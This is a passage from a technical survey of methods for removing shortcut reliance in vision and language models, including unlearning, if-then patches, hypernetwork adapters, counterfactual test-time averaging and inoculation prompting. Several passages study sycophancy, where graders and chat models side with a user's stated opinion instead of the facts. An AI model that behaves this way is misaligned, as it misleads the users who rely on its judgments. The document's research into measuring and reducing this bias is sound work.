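The study of 194 models by Sarridis and colleagues gives little reason to expect that larger CLIP models rely less on backgrounds and might therefore not need such edits. Model size correlates with worst-group accuracy on CelebA, at 0.48, but larger models also tend to differ in their training data and image resolution. In 26 comparisons where only the size of the image network varied, the larger model was more accurate on ImageNet in 25, by 2.6 points on average. Worst-group accuracy, however, fell by an average of 0.6 points on CelebA and 4.2 on UrbanCars, with wide variation.

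General accuracy also does not reliably predict accuracy on the worst group. Three models that scored 83% to 85% on ImageNet scored 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4% on the worst UrbanCars group.

Training data had a more consistent effect. Worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars correlated at 0.41 with the amount of data. It averaged 78.7% for models trained on a curated set of about 2 billion pairs, compared with 54.1% for an unfiltered set of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute this gap to curation alone. That claim is too strong because the averages cover models with different designs, though their comparisons of otherwise similar models also favor curated data. The study did not test embedding edits, so it does not show how much an edit would improve a model trained on better data.

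### Changing weights instead of vectors

An edit to a vector leaves the association in the network. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) changes the weights instead, mainly in models that answer questions about images. Its method, PURGE, builds two sets of images, and a description defines them in the version that usually works best. A language model proposes cues that tend to appear with an object, and a detector finds those cues in the images. Images with the object but not the cue form the retain set, and images with the cue but not the object form the forget set. With boats and harbors, for example, a boat on a trailer belongs in the retain set and an empty harbor in the forget set. Training minimizes

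$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}$$

The retain term keeps the answer "yes" likely when the object is present. The forget term lowers the probability of "yes" when the cue is present without the object. In the most effective variant, the forget term has the strongest effect where that probability is still high compared with the original model's.

On Waterbirds with the smaller CLIP, worst-group accuracy was 79.6% and average accuracy was 90.9%. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 77.1% and 81.3%, so the gain was mostly in average accuracy. The paper describes the fine-tuning baseline as a run on its own Waterbirds-derived data, but Yang and colleagues also report 77.1% for fine-tuning with CLIP's original loss. If the number comes from their experiment, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the two sets.

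A more direct test of reliance used images that contained the cues but not the object. The original model reported the object in 56% to 65% of these images, and the PURGE variants reported it in 12% to 23%. A model that had merely learned to answer "no" would also pass this test. However, half the questions in POPE, a separate benchmark, are about objects that are present. The share of those objects that the vision-language model LLaVA-1.6 recognized rose from 54.5% to 96.2%, so the correction did not come from a general tendency to answer "no".

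On a benchmark of 2,400 questions testing spurious correlations, the correction fixed 464 of LLaVA's wrong answers and made only 18 of its correct answers wrong. These counts imply an accuracy of 78.3%, but the paper elsewhere gives 71.9% for what seems to be the same model and benchmark, so the exact numbers of answers fixed and broken are uncertain.

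## Natural-language patches applied at inference

*Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches* (Murty, Manning and colleagues, 2022) proposed patches for text classifiers written in the form "if condition, then consequence". A patch should change the output only on inputs that meet its condition, whereas an embedding edit applies to every input, including those where the shortcut does not mislead the model.

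In one of their examples, a sentiment classifier may mistake the slang in "The tacos were the bomb" for a complaint. A rule that replaces "bomb" with "good" corrects this sentence, but it could also make the classifier label a police report about a bomb in a restaurant as positive. Fine-tuning on more slang reviews can teach the model the same error, because "bomb" would nearly always appear with a positive label. The patch "If food is described as bomb, then food is good" limits the positive meaning to food.

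### The gate and the interpreter

There are two types of patch. An override patch states the label, as in "If review gives 1 or 2 stars, then label is negative". A feature-based patch supplies a fact, such as "food is good", and the model then predicts the label. A feature-based patch suits a review that praises the tacos but complains about a rude waiter, because good food alone does not determine the label.

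For an input $x$ and a patch with condition $c$ and consequence $q$, the patched output is

$$\text{Fix}(x) = g(x,c)\cdot I(x,q) + \big[1 - g(x,c)\big]\cdot f(x)$$

The gate $g(x,c)$ estimates the probability that condition $c$ holds for input $x$. The interpreter $I(x,q)$ predicts the label from the input and the consequence $q$, and $f(x)$ is the original prediction. For an override patch, the interpreter outputs the label in the patch.

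Suppose the classifier gives the taco review a 0.2 probability of being positive, the interpreter gives 0.95, and the gate is 0.9. The result is $0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.875$, so the prediction changes to positive. If the gate is 0.02 for the police report and the other two numbers are the same, the result is $0.02 \times 0.95 + 0.98 \times 0.2 = 0.215$, so the probability hardly changes.

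When there are several patches, the system computes a gate value for each and applies only the patch with the highest value. Adding or deleting a patch changes no weights, so developers can revise patches without retraining. But the original error stays in the classifier and reappears wherever the gate value is wrongly low.

The if-then form does not suit every failure description. For example, "The model relies on the background" identifies what the model should stop using but provides nothing to put after "then".

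### Training on invented patches

Murty and colleagues built the gate and the interpreter from T5-large, a language model that predates GPT-3. They trained the model first on the task, then on sentences and patches generated from templates such as "The [aspect] at the restaurant was [adjective]". The gate learned to give a condition that holds for a sentence a higher score than randomly chosen conditions, and the interpreter learned to predict the label.

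An interpreter can fit such data without using the patch, because a word like "greasy" in "The food was greasy" already gives the label. Murty and colleagues therefore replaced many of the adjectives with nonsense words such as "wug" and "zubin", whose meaning varied from example to example. Only the patch specified whether "wug" food was good or bad in a given example.

Even with nonsense words, the interpreter could ignore the sentence and answer "positive" whenever the patch contains "food is good". The training data therefore also made the label independent of the consequence. One way to do that is to pair "food is good" with some sentences that also describe terrible service. On tests where the patch supplied necessary information, accuracy was 70.6% with the nonsense words and 55.6% without them.

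In a controlled sentiment test, override patches gave the right label in every case where they applied and changed no prediction where they did not. Murty and colleagues also put the patches into the prompt of the original T5 model. This raised its accuracy from 50% to 68.7% where a patch applied, but changed more than a third of its predictions where the patch did not apply.

The controlled test for relation extraction, in which the model judged whether two people in a sentence are married, was less favorable to patches. Accuracy was 14.5% for the original model, 35.8% after training on the invented data with no patch in use, and 47.2% with patches, so about two thirds of the gain came from the extra training. Keyword rules reached 45.8%.

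### Results on real text

For the main experiments, Murty and colleagues looked at 10 to 20 of the model's errors on each test and wrote patches for them. They report 1 to 7 patches per test, though their appendix lists 8 for slang. The table shows accuracy in percent, except for the marriage test, which uses F1, a score that combines the share of predicted marriages that are correct with the share of real marriages the model finds.

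| Test | Original | Extra training, no patches | Keyword rules | Patches in the prompt | Patches with a gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews that mention stars | 93.1 | 93.6 | 92.7 | 90.8 | 94.5 |
| Reviews with slang | 89.1 | 88.6 | 91.9 | 85.2 | 93.2 |
| Slang words in their usual sense | 100.0 | 100.0 | 88.1 | 70.1 | 100.0 |
| Clothing reviews | 89.6 | 88.9 | 90.0 | 88.3 | 90.1 |
| Marriage (F1) | 65.5 | 61.4 | 61.0 | 65.7 | 72.9 |

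The patches raised accuracy by 0.5 to 4.1 points over the original model, and F1 by 7.4 points. On clothing reviews, they beat keyword rules by only 0.1 points. The gate's contribution is clearer in the slang tests, where the patches corrected predictions on slang reviews without changing any on the 67 control sentences, while keyword rules made predictions on those sentences worse.

Another test used reviews that praise the food and criticize the service, or the reverse. Each patch specified which of the two should decide the label. The model's predictions matched this rule in 79.6% of cases with patches, compared with 52.1% without them. Where no patch applied, 99.4% of its predictions stayed the same.

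Murty and colleagues also measured how many labeled examples fine-tuning needs to match the patches. Fine-tuning needed more than 100 examples on the star and marriage tests. On the slang test, 16 were enough, but accuracy on the control sentences fell considerably as the number of examples grew.

This comparison favors the patches in two ways. The patch writer had read labeled errors, and finding 10 to 20 errors from a model with 93.6% accuracy requires labeling roughly 160 to 310 reviews. The fine-tuning examples also came from the whole test set, so the model already classified most of them correctly. Fine-tuning on the errors that the writer had read would be a fairer test.

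### Why single patches did harm

On the marriage test, six of the seven patches lowered F1 below the original 65.5 when used alone, the worst of them to 49.4. All seven together raised it to 72.9. Murty and colleagues write that every patch lowered performance in isolation, but the patch "If $p_1$ and $p_2$ have a son, then label is positive" reached 66.8. Some of the harm came from the extra training, which had lowered F1 to 61.4 before any patch was added. Three of the seven patches raised F1 above that level when used alone.

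Murty and colleagues attribute this to the gate's values being too high in absolute terms but often in the right order. For example, given the sentence "Ann and Bob have a daughter", the gate might give 0.7 to one patch's false condition, "Bob is the daughter of Ann", and 0.9 to a second patch's true condition, "Ann and Bob have a daughter". If the library contains only the first patch, the system applies it and predicts that Ann and Bob are not married. If it contains both, the system applies the second because its value is higher.

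They also checked by hand whether the chosen patch's condition was true. It was true for only 42.9% of the predictions that changed. It was true for 72.3% of the changes that produced a correct answer, so more than a quarter of the corrections came from a patch that should not have applied. A higher score is therefore not enough to show that a patch corrected the failure it describes.

This also makes patches harder to reverse than they seem. A patch may be harmless only because another patch usually gets a higher gate value, so deleting that other patch can make the first one harmful.

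The method also applies only one patch at a time, so it cannot combine "caviar is a kind of food" with a patch about how people describe food. Developers have to write the training templates before they know what the failures are, and Murty and colleagues expect poor results on new types of patch, such as one that requires counting. Six of the seven marriage patches closely resembled the training templates, which already included "If Entity1 and Entity2 have children, then label is positive". The gate has to run once for each patch, so computation grows in proportion to the number of patches unless a faster search first selects a few candidates.

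### Conditional corrections in the prompts of current models

Murty and colleagues found that the largest models then available, including GPT-3, also misapplied patches placed in the prompt. Current models handle simple conditions much better. In *Test, then Route* (Thavarasa and Sukumar, 2026), three open models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families followed rules such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat" with 93% to 100% accuracy in six languages. The prompts included eight worked examples, and the condition was trivial to check.

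Thavarasa and Sukumar also found something like a gate inside the models by copying the internal vector at one layer from one run into another. At a middle layer, copying from a run where the condition was false switched the answer almost every time, while copying from a run where the condition was true but the rule's two answers were swapped almost never did. That layer therefore represents whether the condition holds, not which word to output. The direction that switched "dog" and "cat" did not work for "fox" and "owl", so they found no equally general mechanism for choosing the output.

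Corrections in the prompt can also help with harder tasks. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) turned the first invalid action in each failed plan into a written note and added the notes to Claude Haiku 4.5's prompt. On 100 new problems, four scores rose from between 0 and 26 to between 53 and 63. These gains show that the model used the notes, but not whether it would ignore a note that did not apply.

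Long instructions are harder for models to follow. *AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 707 instructions from real agent applications, with an average of 12 requirements each. The models met 24% to 42% of the conditional requirements, compared with 46% to 60% of those stated plainly. The models, including GPT-4o and o1-mini, were from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better. The benchmark leaves out requirements whose condition is false, so it measures how often a model fails to apply a correction but not how often it applies one where it shouldn't.

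*COUNTERMEM* (Pu, Tang and Zhang, 2026) directly tested the effect of applying corrections where they don't fit. The system stores corrections from failed tasks together with the conditions for using them. For example, a database query for people aged "at least 18" may wrongly use "> 18", which should be corrected to "≥ 18". A later request for people "strictly above 18" looks similar, but the same correction would make that query wrong. With the language model gpt-oss-120b, stored corrections raised scores by an average of 12.6 points over 12 benchmarks, but applying them to unsuitable decisions could reverse the gains.

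So the condition matters even with current models. However, the gains do not reflect the language model's judgment alone, because a separately trained selector decides whether to show it a correction. Like Murty and colleagues, Pu and colleagues separate deciding whether to apply a correction from applying it.

Often nobody has stated the condition under which a correction applies. *Decision Context* (2026) notes that users' corrections can look like casual remarks, such as a request to put the dollar symbol next to amounts, and may not make clear which other cases they cover. Automatically written lessons have the same problem. In *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026), an agent had learned to request pages of results until one contained fewer items than the page limit. It assumed a limit of 20 when the default was 5, so it stopped after the first page and failed a task it had previously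 passed. The lesson caused this failure even though many runs had produced it independently. The fix was to rewrite the lesson by hand so that the agent continues until a page is empty.

*MemDev-Bench* (2026) identifies 115 coding-agent failures in which stored experience visibly influenced the wrong decision, such as applying an old fix to the wrong component. The agents tended to follow the stored solution without checking it against the current task.

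A correction should also be compared with a baseline that has no stored advice. *After the Fix* (2026) points out that repairing a misleading memory may only restore the performance lost to that memory. Similarly, on the marriage test, the patches gained 11.5 points over the model with the extra training, but 4.1 of those points only made up for a drop caused by that training.

### From a description to weights

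A different approach puts the description into the weights instead of the prompt. It uses a hypernetwork, a network whose output is the weights of another network. To keep the output small, the hypernetwork produces a LoRA adapter, two narrow matrices $A$ and $B$ whose product is added to a weight matrix:

$$W' = W + \alpha BA$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2025), in *Text-to-LoRA*, trained such a hypernetwork on 479 tasks with 128 descriptions each. Given the description of a new task, it generates an adapter in one pass, without any examples of the task.

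The base language model, Mistral-7B, averaged 55.8% on ten benchmarks by itself, 60.6% with the task description in its prompt, and 67.7% with an adapter generated from that description. But a single fixed adapter trained on all the tasks reached 66.3% without using a description at inference. Most of the improvement therefore came from general training, and adapting to the description added 1.4 points.

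Charakorn and colleagues also tested control descriptions, using a version of the hypernetwork that had learned to reproduce adapters for nine benchmarks. The unmodified model's individual scores on these benchmarks average 57.8%.

| Description given to the hypernetwork | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Correct, seen in training | 73.3 |
| Correct, new wording | 72.2 |
| Random strings | 63.5 |
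| Description of a different task | 51.4 |

The content of the description clearly matters, since a wrong description made the model perform worse than it did with no adapter. Yet random strings produced, on average, more than a third of the gain from correct descriptions. Results varied widely between versions of the hypernetwork. With random strings, the two larger versions scored about 68% and the smallest scored 53.9%.

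*vSFT* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to descriptions of failures rather than tasks. An agent attempts a task, a language model writes feedback on what went wrong, and a hypernetwork turns the feedback into an adapter for the next attempt. The agent gets up to ten attempts.

With a small model, Qwen3-4B, Wen and colleagues' method succeeded on 92.7% of simulated household tasks, compared with 78.8% for Reflexion, which keeps feedback in the prompt. On a simulated shopping site, the rates were 49.0% and 30.8%. An existing hypernetwork trained to absorb documents produced almost no successes until they trained it further on successful attempts. This training could account for part of the gain, but ordinary fine-tuning followed by feedback in the prompt reached only 83.1% on the household tasks, and the new method succeeded on only 64.7% of first attempts, before any feedback.

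An adapter has no separate gate, so it changes the weights for every input until someone removes it. Any condition in the feedback must take effect through those changed weights. This was not a problem in the main experiments because each adapter served only the task that had just failed. Wen and colleagues also merged many adapters into one, which improved first attempts on tasks that had not contributed feedback. This suggests that the feedback contained generally useful advice, but it does not show that a correction stays within its condition. A test like the slang control would measure whether it does, using inputs that resemble the failure but need no correction.

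Merging is also relevant to the limit of one patch at a time. Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) found in *Latent Merger* that combining the hypernetwork's internal representations before it generates the weights works better than combining finished adapters. However, their adapters store document contents, and corrections can contradict one another in ways that separate documents may not.

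## Rewriting the input to neutralize a named shortcut

Instead of changing the model with a patch or an adapter, one can change the text it is given. Suppose someone asks a language model to grade a solution to a math problem and adds "I think this solution is correct". A model that tends to agree with its users will lean towards "correct". A program can replace that sentence with "I think this solution is incorrect", ask again and average the two answers, so that the result is the same whichever opinion the user gave.

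Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) developed this idea into a method, CTTA, in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*. The user names a shortcut and lists its possible values, such as the opinions a person might add or the possible genders of a biography's subject. An editor, usually a second language model, writes one version of the input for each value and changes nothing else. The original model classifies every version, and CTTA takes a weighted average of its probabilities. Training on counterfactual edits uses the same kind of rewriting but requires labeled data and access to the model's weights.

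### Shortcut-invariant predictors

The theory assumes that the label shapes the text. In a biography labeled by occupation, the occupation determines the job-related content, such as duties, and gender determines the names and pronouns. Gender and occupation may be correlated, but among people with the same occupation, gender must be unrelated to the job-related content. The theory also assumes that only the association between the shortcut and the label changes between training and use.

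Let $\mathcal{P}$ be the set of all data distributions that differ only in that association, and let $R_P(f)$ be the average loss of a predictor $f$ on distribution $P$. The predictor is shortcut-invariant if

$$R_P(f) = R_{P'}(f) \quad \text{for all } P, P' \in \mathcal{P}$$

Matton and colleagues build on *Causally motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (2021), which defined the same property for methods that work during training. A predictor that always outputs 0.5 also satisfies the definition, so the goal is the shortcut-invariant predictor with the lowest loss. Under the assumptions above, this predictor is $f^*(x) = P(Y = 1 \mid x_Y)$, the probability of label 1 given only the label-relevant content $x_Y$.

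### Weighting the edited versions

Let $x^{(s)}$ be the version of input $x$ with shortcut value $s$, and $m(x^{(s)})$ the model's probability of label 1 for that version. The CTTA prediction is

$$f(x) = \sum_{s} w_s(x)\, m(x^{(s)}), \qquad \sum_s w_s(x) = 1$$

The optimal weight is $w_s(x) = P_{\text{train}}(s \mid x_Y)$, the probability of shortcut value $s$ given the label-relevant content in the training data. If the model has learned the training data perfectly, then $m(x^{(s)})$ is the probability of label 1 given both the content and $s$. Averaging over $s$ with these weights gives the probability of label 1 given the content alone, which is $f^*(x)$.

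Suppose the two labels are equally common and the shortcut has two values. Value $a$ has probability 0.05 under label 1 and 0.95 under label 0, and value $b$ has the reverse. Based on content alone, one text has a 0.7 probability of label 1, so the odds are $0.7/0.3 = 2.33$. Setting the shortcut to $a$ divides the odds by 19, and setting it to $b$ multiplies them by 19. The model then gives label 1 a probability of 0.109 for the version with $a$ and 0.978 for the version with $b$.

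Equal weights give an average of 0.544. The optimal weight for $a$ is $0.7 \times 0.05 + 0.3 \times 0.95 = 0.32$, which leaves 0.68 for $b$:

$$0.32 \times 0.109 + 0.68 \times 0.978 = 0.70$$

These weights are larger for $b$ because the content suggests label 1, and $b$ usually appeared with label 1 in training. They do not depend on whether the original text contained $a$ or $b$, so the prediction is still shortcut-invariant.

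Averaging with equal weights ranks texts correctly but gives the wrong probabilities. Each shortcut value shifts the log-odds by the same amount for every text, so a text whose content supports label 1 more strongly than another's also has the higher probability in every edited version, and therefore in the average. But the averages are poorly calibrated, meaning they do not match how often label 1 is correct. For example, content that supports label 1 with probability 0.9 gets an average of only 0.658. This matters if a decision depends on the probability itself rather than only on the ranking.

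### Three checks for choosing the weights

Users of a finished model usually don't have its training data, so they cannot compute the optimal weights. Matton and colleagues estimate the weight of each edited text by dividing the probability the language model assigns to it by the sum of the probabilities of all versions. For this to work, the model's text probabilities must match the training data, and the edited versions must differ in probability only because of the shortcut.

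The second condition is easy to violate. A text's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words, so one awkward phrase can outweigh everything else. If the editor's wording made version $b$ in the example 20 times less likely, the weights would change from 0.32 and 0.68 to 0.90 and 0.10, and the prediction would fall from 0.70 to 0.19.

Select-CTTA therefore runs three checks on a batch of unlabeled inputs. It uses the estimated weights if all three pass and equal weights otherwise.

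1. **Is the shortcut strong enough to matter?** The method finds the two shortcut values whose versions differ most in the model's average log-odds. If the difference is below 0.5, any choice of weights gives nearly the same prediction. In the example, it is 5.9.
2. **Have the weights collapsed?** Some inputs should have lopsided weights, but if the median weight of one value is above 0.8, the editor's wording or the model's general preference for certain phrases may be responsible. A similar test compares the two values from the first check.
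3. **Do the weights agree with the classifications?** If the model treats $b$ as a sign of label 1, the weight of $b$ should be higher for texts whose content points to label 1. The method requires a rank correlation of at least 0.5 between the two.

Matton and colleagues set these thresholds before running the checks. They recommend strict thresholds because, if the theory holds, using equal weights when they aren't needed harms only calibration, while using bad estimates can also harm the ranking.

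### Results when the correlation reverses

Six open models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters were tested on two tasks. In math grading, the shortcut is an added sentence saying that the solution is correct, that it is incorrect, or that the user is unsure. In occupation classification, the model must tell attorneys from paralegals, and the shortcut is gender. The models were fine-tuned on data with a 95% correlation between the shortcut and the label, then tested on data with the correlation reversed. In the math test data, for example, most correct solutions came with a sentence calling them incorrect.

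The table gives AUROC, the probability that a random example with label 1 scores higher than a random example with label 0. Chance is 0.5. "All tokens" means the model learned to predict both the input text and the label, and "label only" means it learned to predict only the label.

| Method | Math, all tokens | Occupation, all tokens | Math, label only | Occupation, label only | Math, no fine-tuning | Occupation, no fine-tuning |
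|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.062 | 0.271 | 0.077 | 0.378 | 0.113 | 0.762 |
| Shortcut deleted from the input | 0.659 | 0.919 | 0.662 | 0.942 | 0.619 | 0.785 |
| CTTA, equal weights | 0.700 | 0.913 | 0.676 | 0.945 | 0.609 | 0.792 |
| CTTA, estimated weights | 0.745 | 0.930 | 0.654 | 0.814 | 0.621 | 0.793 |
| Select-CTTA | 0.725 | 0.930 | 0.676 | 0.945 | 0.609 | 0.792 |
| Fine-tuning on balanced data | 0.688 | 0.938 | 0.791 | 0.945 | – | – |

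The uncorrected math graders followed the user's opinion so closely that they ranked nearly every incorrect solution above the correct ones. CTTA reversed this, and equal weights produced most of the gain. Deleting the opinion or the signs of gender did nearly as well. Choosing the weights had a larger effect on calibration. On the occupation task with all-token training, the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies was 0.572 without correction, 0.176 with equal weights and 0.051 with Select-CTTA.

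The checks also guarded against poor weight estimates. After label-only training, the model's text probabilities no longer necessarily reflected the association it had learned, and using the estimated weights lowered AUROC on occupation to 0.814. Select-CTTA used equal weights for occupation instead, which kept AUROC at 0.945.

With equal weights and all-token training, the math graders ranked solutions well (AUROC 0.700) but classified them with only 51.9% accuracy, where chance is 50%. The training data explains much of this gap. Both "correct" and "unsure" opinions usually went with correct solutions, so two of the three edited versions raise the average. If the model had learned these proportions exactly, a solution whose content supported "correct" at only 0.14 would still get an average above 0.5.

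Matton and colleagues write that Select-CTTA often approaches the performance of training on balanced data. It does for occupation, but in math it scored higher than balanced data with all-token training (0.725 against 0.688) and much lower with label-only training (0.676 against 0.791). They suggest that the estimated weights act as an additional grader, because a model trained on the correlation assigns a high probability to "I think this solution is correct" after a solution that looks correct. Someone with labeled data and access to the model's weights would still get the best math grader by training on balanced data with the label-only loss.

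The reversed test is an extreme case. When the opinion or gender was unrelated to the label, Select-CTTA with all-token training raised AUROC from 0.563 to 0.725 in math and from 0.747 to 0.924 in occupation. When the correlation was the same as in training, it lowered AUROC from 0.961 to 0.725 in math and from 0.988 to 0.921 in occupation. A user who removes a shortcut gives up whatever accuracy it provided, so the method makes sense only if the correlation may change or if using it would be unfair.

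### Out-of-context prompting

Cotta and Maddison (2024), in *Test-Time Fairness and Robustness in Large Language Models*, earlier proposed out-of-context prompting, a similar procedure in which the same model edits and classifies the text. The method prompts the model to rewrite the text without the shortcut, add a randomly chosen value of the shortcut, and classify the result. It repeats these steps several times and takes a majority vote.

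The aim is stratified invariance. If $\hat{Y}(z)$ is the prediction when the shortcut has value $z$, then

$$P(\hat{Y}(z) = y \mid u) = P(\hat{Y}(z') = y \mid u)$$

for every prediction $y$, every pair of values $z$ and $z'$, and every value $u$ of some chosen variable, often the true label. For example, among people who really are surgeons, the model should label men and women as surgeons equally often. The rewriting prompts include $u$ so that the new text preserves it, or the model's own guess if $u$ is unknown.

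This guarantee applies to groups, and individual predictions can still depend on chance. In the example with probabilities 0.109 and 0.978, each round's vote for label 0 or label 1 depends on the shortcut value drawn. The majority vote is then a coin toss, even though the content gives label 1 a probability of 0.7. It still satisfies the definition because it does not depend on the original shortcut value.

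Real shortcuts are often weaker than the one in this example, and Cotta and Maddison got better results than it suggests. They measured bias as the largest difference in positive predictions between two groups, such as men and women, within a stratum. Out-of-context prompting reduced bias in 23 of 27 combinations of task and model, compared with 14 for the best instruction to avoid bias. The average F1 score changed by no more than 0.05. They used three rounds in most cases but only one for GPT-4-turbo, because of the cost.

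In Matton and colleagues' tests without fine-tuning, out-of-context prompting reached 0.552 in math and 0.777 in occupation, below CTTA in both. However, CTTA had better editing. It swapped the opinion sentences by rule and used Claude Opus to edit biographies, while out-of-context prompting relied on the small models themselves to make the edits.

### System 2 Attention

A program can also remove the shortcut and classify only what is left. In *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*, Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023) asked a language model to extract the part of a prompt that was not the user's opinion and then answer from that part alone. Matton and colleagues treat this as CTTA with all the weight on one neutral version of the input. This method does not require a list of values.

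Weston and Sukhbaatar tested LLaMA-2-70B-chat on 200 prompts from SycophancyEval, a benchmark that adds remarks such as "I think the answer is Johnny Depp but I'm really not sure" to factual questions. Accuracy was 82.0% without the remarks and 62.8% with them. Adding an instruction to answer in an unbiased way raised it to 71.7%, and System 2 Attention, which rewrites the prompt before the model answers, raised it to 80.3%. Accuracy was 74.5% when the model could see both the rewritten prompt and the original, so the method works better when the original is removed.

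Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, found the same problem in GPT-4.1. They asked it for yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, and compared its log-odds with those for the same case without race or gender. The average difference was 3.85. It rose to 4.64 when they told the model to ignore race and gender, and to 9.24 when they asked what it would have decided without knowing them. It was 7.25 when they added a redacted version to the conversation. These instructions reduced the systematic preference for some groups, but they moved individual decisions further from the decisions made without race or gender.

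Giving the model an answer from a separate copy that had seen only the redacted text worked much better, but the model could still override that answer. In disputes between the user and another person, GPT-4.1 followed the copy's answer 83% of the time when the copy sided with the user and 76% of the time when it did not. CTTA avoids such overrides by combining the answers with a fixed formula.

A model can learn to associate a neutral version of the input with a particular label. In the math training data, "I'm unsure whether this solution is correct" accompanied 47.5% of correct solutions and 2.5% of incorrect ones, so the models could learn it as a sign of correctness. After all-token training, using only that version gave the same AUROC as using equal weights (0.700), but its calibration error was 0.447, compared with 0.153 for equal weights. Matton and colleagues prefer equal weights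 for this reason.

### What the method requires

CTTA can correct a shortcut only if someone has named it and can list its values. It also leaves in any cues that correlate with the shortcut but that the edit doesn't change. For example, if women's biographies mentioned family law more often, changing the pronouns would not remove that cue.

The editor must change only the shortcut, which language models often fail to do. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) studied such rewrites as a way to test reward models, which score responses when developers train a language model. They added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel and had GPT-4o rewrite each review to begin with a consonant. GPT-4o also fixed the typos, and one review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, which could be mistaken for a penalty on opening vowels. The score stayed at −5.6 when GPT-4o rewrote that review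 to begin with a vowel again. Comparing the two rewrites cancels the effect of the typos, provided the editor makes the same unwanted changes in both directions. CTTA could do the same by replacing the original text with a version that the editor has changed and then changed back.

The occupation results come from unusually careful editing. Claude Sonnet judged each of Claude Opus's rewrites, which then went through five automatic checks, and Matton and colleagues discarded the rewrites that failed. They also restricted the paralegal test set to biographies that the editor could write in male, female and neutral versions, so the results may be too optimistic for texts that are harder to edit. By their counts, at least 456 of the 582 biographies in the reversed test were already edited versions.

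The computation grows with the number of values because each one needs an edit and a classification. Gender takes two versions and the math opinions take three, so correcting both at once would take six. Averaging over the possible orders of multiple-choice answers is another special case of CTTA, and four options have 24 orders. Estimating the weights also requires the model's probabilities for the input text, which many commercial services do not provide.

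## Naming the shortcut in the training prompt

CTTA edits and classifies several versions of every input. Inoculation prompting, which two teams proposed in October 2025, changes only the training prompts. The training data remain flawed, but each prompt includes an instruction to produce the flawed behavior. When developers later use the model without that instruction, it shows the behavior less than it would after ordinary training on the same data.

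Suppose every restaurant review in the training data that mentions ambiance has a high score. A developer who uses inoculation prompting keeps all the reviews and their scores, and adds a sentence to each prompt saying that reviews that mention ambiance have higher scores, instead of telling the model to ignore this shortcut.

### The restaurant-review experiment

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the open language model Llama 3 8B Instruct to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. Each prompt contained a review and tags for the concepts it mentions, such as "food" or "ambiance". They selected the training data so that reviews mentioning ambiance always had a score of 3 or 4, and all others had 0, 1 or 2. They reversed this link in the test data, so a model that relied on ambiance would do badly. They computed accuracy for each score, averaged the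 results, and repeated the training at least ten times.

They tried six inoculation prompts, including "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews." With the best prompt, the model recovered most of the accuracy it had lost to the spurious correlation. Even the worst prompt did substantially better than ordinary training followed by a corrective instruction at test time, so the result does not depend on picking the best prompt afterwards. The corrective instruction alone made only a small difference.

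More precise descriptions of the affected reviews worked better. "Reviews with ambiance in the Review categories" did better than "Reviews about ambiance", probably because it refers to the tags in the prompt. Stating the correlation also worked better than telling the model to give those reviews a higher score. But the most exact description, which listed the scores for both kinds of review, did slightly worse than simpler ones.

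Two control descriptions named food or shoe size instead of ambiance, and both did much worse. The gain therefore depends on naming the right feature rather than just on adding a sentence to the training prompt. The method also worked in a second experiment, where food was the shortcut and the prompts had no concept tags.

### Why asking for the shortcut could prevent it

In a separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) suggest that the instruction makes the flawed data less surprising to the model. If the instruction already accounts for the behavior, training does less to make it the model's default.

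Suppose a lukewarm review that mentions ambiance is labeled 4, and before training the model gives "4" a probability of 0.2. With the usual loss, $-\log p$, training raises the logit for "4" in proportion to $1 - p$, which is 0.8. If the instruction about ambiance raises the probability to 0.8, then $1 - p$ falls to 0.2 and the upward push on the logit is a quarter as strong. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) calls this "explaining away" and derives a similar result for training on preferences.

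Wichers and colleagues turn the idea into a rough formula:

$$T_{\text{after}} - T_{\text{before}} = k\,(T_{\text{data}} - T_{\text{prompted}})$$

The left side is the change in how strongly the model shows a behavior without the instruction. $T_{\text{data}}$ is the level of the behavior in the training data, and $T_{\text{prompted}}$ is the level that the instruction produces in the untrained model. The factor $k$ measures how well changes learned with the instruction carry over to prompts without it.

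Suppose reliance on ambiance starts at 10 on a 100-point scale, the level in the data is 90, and $k$ is 0.8. An irrelevant instruction leaves the prompted level at 10, so reliance rises by $0.8 \times 80 = 64$, to 74. An instruction that raises the prompted level to 70 limits the rise to $0.8 \times 20 = 16$, so reliance ends at 26.

The formula predicts that prompts which elicit the shortcut more strongly before training will inoculate better. In the ambiance experiment, the correlation between elicitation and inoculation was 0.90. Wichers and colleagues measured elicitation as the untrained model's performance on reviews with the training correlation minus its performance on reviews with the reverse correlation. But the 0.90 figure also includes neutral and irrelevant prompts, and the paper lists only nine training prompts for this dataset, six of them relevant. Much of the correlation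 may therefore come from the difference between relevant and irrelevant prompts, which makes it weaker evidence that elicitation can rank the six relevant prompts.

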